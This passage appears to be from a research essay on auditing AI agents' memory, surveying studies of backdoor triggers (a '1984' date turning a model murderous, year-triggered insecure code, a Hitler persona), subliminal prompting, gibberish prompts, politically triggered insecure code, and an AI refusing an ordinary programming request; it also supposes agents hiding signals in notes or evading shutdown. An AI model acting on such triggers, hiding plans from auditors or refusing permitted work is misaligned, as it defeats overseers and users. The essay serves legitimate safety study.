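Averages like this can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested 49 combinations in which one model received a prompt developed for another. Performance on chess puzzles improved in 31 of them, worsened in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%.

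*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found that ten prompts developed on a small Qwen model, used unedited, made the writing of two much larger Qwen models more varied and original. Prompts from Llama and Mistral models increased the variety of the small Qwen model's writing only about two-thirds as much as its own prompts did. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut each prompt down to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then ran it on five others. Most of the shortened prompts transferred, but one from Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five, presumably because it had lost words that only the other models needed.

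Which prompt works best carries over less reliably from one model to another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an earlier finding that prompt rankings agree only weakly across models, with a score of 0.238 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Two models can both follow a pair of instructions reasonably well and still do better with different ones.

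Most of these prompts came from a deliberate search for whatever suited a particular model, so they probably transfer worse than ordinary memory entries like "The user is vegetarian," which aren't tailored to any model. But an agent that saves notes about what worked and deletes what didn't is slowly doing the same kind of search. After a few months, its working notes may be more closely adapted to its current model than anyone intended.

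The effect of odd text doesn't always depend on which model reads it. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) started with ordinary prompts and searched for replacement strings that had the same effect on the model Vicuna. The results were mostly gibberish to people. The paper then tested 100 of these strings on other models, and on every model except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half produced answers that a GPT-4 judge considered faithful to the original prompt. The models differed much less from each other than from people in how they interpreted the strings. An auditor could respond with a rule that depends only on the text, such as rejecting any entry she can't understand.

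Wang's *PromptBridge* tries to correct for the change of model. It learns a mapping from prompts that suit one model to prompts that suit another, then applies the mapping to prompts for new tasks. Wang reports that this consistently improves accuracy. A developer could in principle run a memory store through such a mapping at each upgrade. This would reword many entries to try to keep the agent's behaviour the same, and an auditor comparing the old and new files would need to test both models to find out whether the behaviour had changed.

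## Names and dates that one model has been trained to act on

An auditor can see afterwards why an upgraded model overreacts to "include a final verification step", because the line is about checking. But training can also attach a behaviour to a word when no reader could guess the connection from the text. Researchers have done this deliberately, often with a made-up name or a date, and the resulting models are the clearest examples.

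### An assistant called Quokka

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In these descriptions, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training text contained no examples of the chatbots answering questions. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether they answered as that chatbot should.

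Out-of-context reasoning is when a model acts on something it learned in training that doesn't appear in the prompt. If an agent's memory contained the line "This assistant is called Quokka", an auditor would take it for a harmless name, and with most models she would be right. But a model trained on descriptions of Quokka as an assistant that always replies with the same slogan might answer every question with that slogan.

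After training on hundreds of copies of each description, GPT-3 was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways. GPT-3 was right 17% of the time after training on the rewordings, which are also more realistic because ordinary training data tends to repeat a fact in many different wordings.

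Accuracy rose further when the training text also included worked examples for three other chatbots, which weren't part of the test. The table lists results for four sizes of GPT-3, from largest to smallest.

| Model | Average of seven chatbots | Quokka (fixed sentence) | Raccoon (opposite of a word) | Aardvark (calling code) | Pangolin (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
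| curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ada | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages hide large differences between the names. "Quokka" determined every answer the largest model gave, while "Pangolin" had no effect in this test. A model without the training would almost never produce Quokka's sentence, so any forecast based on the name alone will be off by nearly 50 points or more for at least one of the two models. The text around the name mattered too. With other prompt formats, davinci's average ranged from 5% to 42%, so an auditor who tried only one format could easily miss the association.

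She might do better by asking the model what it knows about Quokka. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions when asked, and the larger models' main advantage was in acting on them. The answer would reveal the association but wouldn't show whether the model acts on it.

In a harder version, some training documents said that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best average was 9%, but with one prompt format GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. An auditor who searched the training data for "Latent" would find the documents about who makes Pangolin, but not the ones about it answering in German.

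A last experiment compared two versions of LLaMA-7B whose training text differed by less than 10%. Only one version had seen the descriptions of Pangolin. Both were then trained further with a reward for positive film reviews and a much larger reward for writing in German. The version that had seen the descriptions soon answered in German 88% of the time, while the other never discovered the larger reward. So a small difference in training text can stay hidden until further training causes it to affect a model's behavior.

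### "The current year is 1984"

The trigger can also be an ordinary date, which might make an auditor less curious than a made-up name would. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator.

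A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Usually the training examples pair the trigger with the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The Terminator model learned both its trigger and its hostile behaviour by generalising, apparently with the help of information about the films from its earlier training. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor.

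Suppose a user is writing a detective story set in the past, and her agent saves the line "The current year is 1984" to keep to the period. A person who reads this line will expect phone boxes and no smartphones, and will treat 1990 as the future. If the year seems sinister to that person, it is probably because of George Orwell.

An ordinary model interprets the line in roughly the same way, but less consistently. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues put "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250, into models' system prompts. They asked each model what year it was and checked which tense it used after phrases like "In 1995 there". One small model, a version of OLMo2-1B, stated the year in its prompt 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told that the year was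 1988, the model said so, but still used the past tense for events from years up to 2021. In the detective story, such a model might agree that it is 1984 and then write "In 1990 there was".

For most models, an auditor could allow for this difference from humans. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested twelve models, and none matched its tenses to the stated year more than 53.3% of the time.

The models differed much more in whether they stated the right year at all. Three of the five Qwen3.5 models and OLMo2-7B did so for every year tested, while Gemma3-27B did so for only 29.6%. Gemma may not ignore the line giving the year as often as this suggests, because the test averaged the answers to ten questions and required an exact match, so a few stray answers could turn a mostly correct result into a failure. Two versions of OLMo2-1B provide a better-controlled comparison. The version that scored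 94.6% had been fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, and a version fine-tuned without that sentence scored only 50.7%. A model that isn't told the year and always gives the same answer can be right for only one of the 351 years, so nearly all of both scores comes from the line giving the year. The effect rates therefore differ by about 44 points, and any single forecast based on the text alone must be wrong by at least about 22 points for one of the versions.

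The Terminator model might also give the right year and even get the phone boxes right. But if the user asked what it wanted, it could describe a plan to kill people. The auditor could check the date, the grammar and the user's reasons for saving the line without finding any sign of this, because the ordinary model reads the same sentence.

### Later experiments with other triggers

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits another experiment from the 2025 paper, in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 90 answers to personal questions that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all used the same unusual format. The 2026 paper reports that models trained this way called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked for their name in that format, but behaved normally without it.

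Developers sometimes try to prevent such effects with inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training examples that makes the odd behaviour look like the user's request, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. Here the instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked well when there was no system prompt, with seven of the ten trained models calling themselves Hitler no more than 1% of the time. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

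The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. An auditor who found that line in a memory store would probably take it for a sensible precaution. Its connection to the effect is at least visible afterwards, since both instructions are about unexpected characters. Text whose meaning had no connection to its effect would be even harder to spot.

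The ten models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices during training. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Even if an auditor had read every training example, any single forecast she made for all ten models would be wrong by at least 45 percentage points for at least one of them. The result may not be typical, because with a different inoculation instruction, the Hitler persona returned only when the system prompt was very close to the one used in training.

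Another experiment used a cue closer to what an assistant might remember about its user. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Afterwards, the message "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" drew harmful answers 8.7% of the time, while the same message about a road trip drew none. The model also passed the standard tests, which don't mention fish. The researchers put the cue in the user's message, so the rate for a stored line such as "the user goes fishing on Sundays" could differ.

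They also checked that the effect came from the training and not from the prompts. Models trained on insecure code with an inoculation instruction gave harmful answers under system prompts as harmless as "You are a truthful assistant". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor versions trained on secure code did so. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found "surprising backdoors" after inoculation prompting, using some of the same prompts. It cautions that a proper measurement should correct for each prompt's effect on the model before fine-tuning. An auditor needs this kind of comparison to tell a trained trigger from a prompt that affects every model.

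### Where the missing information is

Longer study sometimes helps a reader understand an obscure note, as when she works out an abbreviation from the notes around it, but it won't help with "The current year is 1984", because whatever distinguishes the Terminator model from an ordinary one lies in its training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's translation function would need a special rule for that year, and the auditor could not learn this from the agent's code or memory.

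If she had the training records, she could find some associations by searching them. A search for "Quokka" would find the descriptions immediately. A search for "Latent" would find only half of the connection to German, and she would have to think to look up Pangolin next. She would find the Terminator association only if she recognised the films behind a set of kindly goals and guessed that the model might switch characters when the date changed.

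Training records also don't show how strongly a model will react. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the same requests for insecure code, each with an educational or other legitimate purpose. When later questions included a similar educational note, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. Results also differ between random seeds, so training records can help in choosing what to test for but can't replace the tests.

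An auditor with access to a model's weights may be able to search them for what the training put there. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fixed a search procedure in advance and ran it on new models. The procedure found the exact trigger in all fourteen runs with ordinary backdoors. On versions of SmolLM2, a small model, with backdoors meant to make the trigger harder to find, it missed two out of eight. Both had the trigger "Pelican dossier", for which the search returned "hawk" or "folder".

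This is encouraging for anyone who can download a model's weights, though most users of commercial assistants can't. Also, researchers had planted the triggers themselves. An association that depends partly on a film the model learned about years earlier may leave a fainter trace in the fine-tuned weights.

### Associations that nobody planted

Experimenters planted these triggers deliberately, but there is now a fair amount of evidence that ordinary training produces similar associations. If it didn't, auditors could reasonably ignore the problem, because no company has a reason to teach its assistant that Quokka repeats a slogan, and an auditor can't be expected to worry about every word that somebody could in principle have tampered with.

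Some of the best evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that it sometimes wrote code in response to formal language when nobody had asked for code. They traced this unintended behavior to words like "elucidate", which appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single set of coding problems. A user's saved preference that the assistant should "elucidate its reasoning" would look harmless in a memory store, but it could lead this model to write code.

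Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 questions about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, with answers that rejected the premise. The model apparently learned to reject any question in that form. To test this, Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of these examples. The models wrongly rejected fewer true inventions when they saw fewer of the examples, or when the researchers added questions about true inventions with correct answers. This is good evidence that the examples caused the error, although the new models didn't go through the full reinforcement learning that a released model gets.

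Such associations can affect one model and not another. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to resemble some of Tülu 3's training exercises, using phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's answers changed little. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less conclusive than the retraining experiment. Still, a memory system could easily put the heading "Context:" above an agent's saved entries, and an auditor would have no reason to object.

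Commercial models have similar quirks. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request with words like "invoice" and "voucher", apparently because it took them as signs of fraud. Murray and colleagues found these cases with an automated search for failures, so they don't show how often users run into them. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. These models' training data is private, so the link to training is inferred from Tülu 3.

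*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the clearest case involving names. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for. Without such a phrase, 19% of the model's code had serious security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test without such a phrase.

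That figure comes from 250 answers, of which 68 contained flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases, and some would show a rise by chance, so the exact size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. The company also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a person on 91% of a sample of 85 answers.

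The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. If a forecaster predicted the same refusal rate for every model, the prediction would be off by about 20 percentage points or more for either DeepSeek-R1 or the Western models. An auditor who knew that the model was Chinese might well have predicted the refusals, but she would have been less likely to predict security holes in code for a bank in Tibet.

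CrowdStrike doesn't know why this happens. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training it to follow the Chinese government's line may have given these names bad associations that spread to other tasks. A smaller model built on Llama and trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed much the same bias, often more strongly. The association may have been passed on through that training, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how the Llama model behaved before it.

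These unplanned associations are less dangerous than a model that turns murderous when told the year is 1984, but they show that a word can have a hidden effect that nobody put there. The DeepSeek-R1 case is the closest to an agent's memory, because the phrase about the customer was in the system prompt, where many assistants load what they remember. An agent working for a Uyghur charity would very likely save the charity's name to its memory in its first week.

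## Text that changes behaviour in ways unrelated to what it says

A developer can guess why DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for a customer in Tibet, because "Tibet" has a political meaning that training could have affected. Other prompts change a model's answers through words or numbers with no evident bearing on the question. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues told Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The model's preference for "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

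A person who read "You love the number 23" would expect it not to affect the choice of animal, so her forecast would be off by 89 points. That is a very large human–model difference. It is also a model–model difference if the number affects other models differently.

### Numbers linked to animals

Zur and colleagues call this subliminal prompting, after subliminal learning. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), a model trained on number lists from another model picks up that model's traits, for example a liking for owls, but only if the two share a base model.

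Their explanation concerns tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model outputs one at a time. The model has a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it computes another vector, h, from the prompt and gives each token t a score:

z_t = u_t · h

Here u_t is the token's fixed vector, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Tokens with higher scores are more probable. Suppose a prompt about loving owls moves h by a small amount ε in the direction of u_owl. The score of "owl" goes up, and the score of "087" changes by ε(u_087 · u_owl). If the two tokens' vectors point in somewhat similar directions, moving h toward either one makes both tokens more likely.

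Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. They argue that some entanglement is unavoidable, because a model has tens of thousands of tokens but its vectors have only thousands of entries, so they can't all be at right angles. For each of 18 animals, they looked for a number that would make the model more likely to name it, and they succeeded for 12. Telling the model to love 087 moved "owl", which had a probability of 1%, into the five most likely tokens, but no number made "dog" or "lion" much more likely.

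In the LessWrong discussion of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, one commenter noted that this evidence doesn't test the mechanism directly. The formula links two tokens that compete for the same place in the output, but in the experiment the number is in the prompt and the animal comes later, so something else has to carry the effect. Another commenter doubted that lack of room caused the overlap, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 1 would mean the same direction. If "owl" and "087" overlap much more than that, the cause is probably how training arranged the vectors.

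The link could also come from text that many models were trained on. A comment on *Was it owl a dream*, an informal attempt to find entanglement inside a small Llama model, suggests that 087 is simply the number that looks most like "OWL". A commenter on the original post suggests 121 as another candidate, because plate 121 of an 1827 book on American birds shows a snowy owl. He had noticed several commercial models connecting the two, though the effect wasn't strong when he tried again.

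An auditor would much prefer to learn that the link came from old bird books. Models from different companies learn from much the same web pages, so they would tend to share such a link, and a well-read person might even spot it. A link that arose from the arrangement of one model's vectors could be missing from the next model.

### From Llama to Qwen

In September, Velmurugan (2026) published a more careful test in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. Only the number or the animal changed in an otherwise fixed prompt, so a general effect of telling a model to love something couldn't explain the results. Velmurugan first asked whether the link runs in both directions. If telling the model to love owls makes certain numbers likelier, does telling it to love those numbers also make "owl" likelier?

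They did, but only slightly. The average correlation was 0.109 in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.085 in the much larger 70B version, but the difference could be due to chance.

Velmurugan also made the measurement the commenters had wanted, comparing the fixed vectors of each animal and number. The similarity between these vectors had a correlation of 0.188 with the number's effect in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Even in the smaller model, similarity explains less than 4% of the variation in the numbers' effects.

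Velmurugan also ran two prompts with different numbers, stopped halfway through the model's layers, and copied the temporary vector at the answer position from one run into the other. In the 70B model, the final animal scores then mostly followed the number in the copied run, with a coefficient of 0.773. In the 8B model the coefficient was 0.038, so copying the vector at that stage made almost no difference. The larger model's temporary vector therefore already carried most of the number's effect by the halfway point, even though its fixed vectors were a worse guide to the result. This means an auditor couldn't get a reliable list of linked words by comparing the fixed vectors in a model's vocabulary. Researchers have also questioned whether entanglement explains subliminal learning. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* found that the training effect doesn't need it, and *Channel Location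 Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that it contributes but isn't dominant.

Velmurugan then tried two small Qwen3 models. Llama has a single token for each number of up to three digits, but Qwen uses three tokens for 087, so the number's score has to combine the probabilities of "0", then "8", then "7". The table gives the average correlation between the two directions for different scoring methods.

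| Scoring method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers, all digits counted | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| Numbers of all lengths, total score | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Numbers of all lengths, average score per digit | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| Average score per digit, adjusted for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

Among numbers of the same length, the correlation in Qwen was close to zero or slightly negative. Averaging the score per digit made one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers differ as groups, in the same way in both directions, so mixing the lengths produced a positive correlation. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. A researcher who used the average per digit would have reported that the link exists in Qwen too, and that it is stronger in Qwen3-1.7B than in either Llama model, but that result comes entirely from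 mixing numbers of different lengths.

This false positive would have been evidence that the two families share the association. Without it, the evidence slightly favours a difference between the models. The Qwen models differ from the Llama models in size, training and design as well as in how they split numbers. They are also smaller and newer than the Qwen model that started to prefer cats. An average near zero over a thousand numbers also doesn't rule out a few strongly associated pairs, which are what Zur and colleagues looked for.

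### Many weak cues together

Boix-Adsera and Tessler (*Model Hypnosis*, August 2026) found that many details of a prompt can together control a model's answer, even when each is too weak to matter much alone and none is relevant to the question. In one case, Qwen3-8B read a short story about a morning walk and then a yes-or-no moral question. It answered "no" 94% of the time after one version of the story and "yes" 99.93% of the time after another version with the same meaning.

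The effect also occurs in recent models that reason before they answer. Boix-Adsera and Tessler moved Gemini 3 Flash from 1% to 99% on one question, and the Terra version of GPT-5.6 from 31% to 87% on another. They focused their tests of commercial models on questions like these, where the model was not already certain.

They also tested the prompts they had selected on each of sixteen models, all run without reasoning, on the other fifteen. In most pairs, the second model's answers shifted in the same direction as the first's, especially when both models came from the same family. For some kinds of cue, though, the agreement could have been due to chance. An auditor who had tested a passage on one model could therefore often predict the direction in which it would shift another model's answers, but would find the size of the shift much harder to predict.

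Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a faint but real association with one of the answers, and that several models have learned this association. They say this possibility needs more research. If it is right, the cues' effect is more like that of the bird book than an accident of one model's vectors.

### Gibberish that several models can read

Research on unreadable prompts gives better evidence that models can agree with each other while differing from people. In the "evil twins" experiments of 2023, the garbled strings that worked on Vicuna also worked on most other models. The GPT-4 judge gave the top mark to Gemini Pro's answers for 75 of the 100 strings, compared with 71 for Vicuna, the model the strings came from.

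The agreement had limits. GPT-4 earned the top mark on 62 strings and Claude 3 Haiku on 36, and any single forecast for both Gemini Pro and Haiku would be off by at least 19.5 points for one of them. *Prompts have evil twins* found that, in a family of models that differed only in size, strings transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones but less well from smaller to larger. A later study, *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), describes such prompts as transferable "at least to some degree".

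In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can extract information from garbled text. They searched for garbled versions of ordinary sentences that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back. Then they gave the garbled versions to five other models and asked questions about the content in plain English. Some of the sentences were about things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer questions about those from what it already knew.

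On those questions, the five models were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original sentences. On simple arithmetic problems they scored 54%, compared with 88%. Duan and colleagues also tested a cruder garbling, shuffling the words of the original and scattering exclamation marks among them. The models then scored 54% on the questions and 27% on the arithmetic, so a fair part of their success with the first kind of garbling required only recognisable words in the wrong order.

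The gap between people and models is smaller than it looks. One of the original sentences is about the stock price of GoldMine Inc. increasing by 20% last week. The garbled version is full of code fragments and bits of German, but it still contains "stock", "price", "20%" and "Inc." A patient person could probably work out the subject, though perhaps not whether the price went up or down, because "increased" is missing. Duan and colleagues conclude that models do something similar, filtering out the noise and inferring the meaning from the remaining words. They didn't test people on the strings, so nobody knows how much better the models are.

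The models shared an ability to use strings that look meaningless to us, but their scores were much closer together when they read plain English. With the original sentences about invented things, all five models scored between 97% and 99%. With the garbled versions, Llama-3-8B scored 63% and Llama-3-70B scored 93%. An auditor could therefore forecast one score for all five models on the readable text and be within 1 point of each, but any single forecast for the garbled text would be at least 15 points off for one of the two Llama models.

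Even so, this is close to the case in which both models reverse an entry and the auditor only has to learn about it once. If several models extract roughly the same information from a garbled string, she can ask any of them to translate it, even one that doesn't run the agent. Translation won't help with "You love the number 23", because any model would correctly tell her that the sentence is about liking a number.

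### Entries that nobody chose for their effect

Most memory entries are fluent sentences that a model saved because they seemed useful, but the striking results in every study above come from text that researchers selected because it had an effect. Zur and colleagues picked the most promising number for each animal. Across all the numbers, the correlation was about 0.1, so an arbitrary number, such as the user's house number, would be almost useless for predicting which animal the model will prefer.

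The prompts were also unlike memory in other ways. Following the wording of earlier experiments, Velmurugan told the model that it loves the number and thinks about it all the time, and asked it to fill its answers with that love. The question that followed was about the model's own preferences, so the model had little else to base its answer on. A memory entry such as "The user lives at number 23" puts much less emphasis on the number, and a request for a recipe determines much more of the answer. None of these experiments used an entry of that kind.

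*Model Hypnosis* gives a better idea of what unselected text does because it reports how much answers varied across random prompts, as well as how far selected prompts could shift them. It measures answers in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one answer. The difference in log-odds between the two most extreme selected prompts was on average about ten times the standard deviation across random prompts.

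Suppose selected prompts could move a model from log-odds of −5 to +5, or from a probability of 0.7% to 99.3%. The standard deviation for random prompts would then be about 1. A random increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of some action to 73%, and a 2% chance to about 5%. So irrelevant details in an ordinary memory store could plausibly affect an agent's close decisions, such as whether to pay a disputed refund, but would seldom make it do something it was otherwise very unlikely to do. This is only a rough guide, because the random prompts changed a whole list or passage and a single memory entry is shorter.

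The reassurance also depends on nobody selecting the entries. Someone who wanted to influence an agent could choose the wording of a document that the agent was likely to summarise or copy into its notes. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that agents might hide signals to each other in ordinary-looking text, although they don't report any agent doing so. A model that did this in its own notes could hide a plan there, contrary to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected.

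### Rewording an entry

An auditor can test whether an effect comes from an entry's wording by paraphrasing the entry. Suppose an entry m raises the rate of some behaviour by 30 points. The auditor writes ten paraphrases, runs the model on each, and finds an average effect of ē. If ē is 28 points, most of the effect comes from something all the versions share, presumably their content. If ē is 4 points, about 26 of the 30 points come from m's particular wording, and replacing m with a typical paraphrase should remove them. In the earlier notation, the part due to wording is e_θ(m) − ē, which the auditor must measure separately for each model.

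There is some evidence that rewording such text weakens its effect. The abstract of *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that paraphrasing the prompts is usually enough to suppress subliminal learning, but this concerns traits that a model acquires in training. The story about the morning walk is more relevant to text that a model reads in its prompt. Its versions all meant the same thing, so their different effects came from the wording, and an auditor who replaced an extreme version with an ordinary paraphrase would probably remove most of the effect.

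However, she would have to reword the right text. Boix-Adsera and Tessler kept a set of cues the same and had Claude write fifteen paraphrases of the sentence around them. In both models they tested, the paraphrases shifted the answers considerably, but the cues' effects relative to one another stayed almost exactly the same. Rewriting the system prompt that introduces a memory store might therefore leave a particular entry's effect unchanged.

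Rewording also can't remove a cue that is part of the content. "The user's favourite number is 23" could become "23 is the number the user likes best", but every faithful version has to include 23. If the number itself affects the model, the effect will survive all ten paraphrases, and the test result will look like an effect of content even though the sentence's meaning doesn't explain it. The same is true of "The current year is 1984" in the Terminator model. A stable result under paraphrase rules out an accident of phrasing, but it doesn't show that the model is responding to the entry as a person would.

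A paraphrase isn't neutral either, because its new words have effects of their own. In the evil twins study, GPT-4 read a hundred of Vicuna's answers and tried to write the prompt that had produced them. In 92% of cases, its fluent attempts changed Vicuna's behaviour more than the best garbled strings did. This wasn't a pure test of paraphrase, because GPT-4 never saw the original prompt and sometimes lost part of it. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it wrote "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which drops the "two". But an auditor who judged only by readability would have picked GPT-4's version as the closer match to the original, and would usually have been wrong about its effect on Vicuna.

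Who does the rewording may also matter. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a biased model can pass its bias to another model that trains on its paraphrases of unrelated sentences, even when the paraphrases are faithful. Comparing the paraphrases with the originals would not reveal the bias, because the meaning is intact. That result is about training, which involves far more paraphrased text than a few reworded lines in a prompt. Still, an auditor who wants to rule out effects of wording would do better to collect paraphrases from several people or unrelated models than to ask the agent's own model to rewrite its notes.

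## What an inspection rule would have to specify

Rewording an entry and rerunning the model takes far more work than reading a file, and few developers would do it for every line unless a rule required it. The argument for treating memory leniently is that people can inspect it, so the strength of that argument depends on what a rule counts as inspection. Another question is whether any real rule relies on this argument.

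### What existing and proposed rules cover

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to put high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, through a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks a system against the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Roughly, a change is substantial if it alters what the system is for, or if it affects the system's compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment.

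Changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's preamble describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

Suppose a recruitment agent saves the line "Managers here prefer retail experience" and from then on ranks applicants with shop jobs higher. This fits the preamble's description of learning, although no model weight has changed. For systems that continue to learn, the Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The agent's note is an output that becomes a later input, so this requirement is probably the closest the Act comes to addressing agent memory.

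An upgrade that replaces the model but keeps the notes is a harder case. If the provider hadn't planned for the upgrade, and the new model used the old notes in a way that broke the Act's requirements, the upgrade would be a substantial modification. But the provider could find this out only by testing the new model with the old notes, and the provisions on learning and modification contain no instructions for such a test.

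Proposals to stop AI from improving itself cover only changes to a model's weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, which include its weights. It would ban runs that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting".

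An agent could write notes to itself for a year, and get much better at its job, without doing any training in this sense. According to the notes to the draft treaty, a research ban would also need to cover advances in inference, which means running a trained model. A researcher who invented a much better memory system might therefore break the treaty, even though an agent could fill an existing one without breaking it.

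*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban AIs from improving other AIs. When a reader on LessWrong objected that this would be too costly, the plan's authors replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than code that people write. A commenter then asked whether this would still cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since optimisation finds their weights.

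An agent's notes fall between these categories, because no person wrote them and no optimisation process found them. An agent that saves a useful lesson has improved an AI if "AI" means the whole agent, but not if it means only the model, which the notes don't change. The improvement can be substantial. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the share of mathematics problems a small Qwen model solved was about eight percentage points higher when it had notes from its own earlier solutions.

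Two bills from September 2026 concern superintelligence more generally. One of them, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, would prohibit developing superintelligence in the UK and "monitor and restrict the precursors". The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it on 8 September (MLex, 2026). He introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

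US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, according to MeriTalk. The bill would create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of those capabilities, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

A duty to monitor capabilities could extend to memory. If an agent can evade a shutdown command only when a certain note is in its input, the capability depends on both the model and the note. An agency that tested the model with an empty memory would miss this capability. If the agency did find it, deleting the note could remove it.

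None of these provisions or summaries mentions an agent's external memory, whether people can read it, or which model reads it. Where a restriction doesn't cover memory, the reason is that changing memory doesn't change the weights. An exemption based on readability would therefore be new, and its best available defence is Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for language agents.

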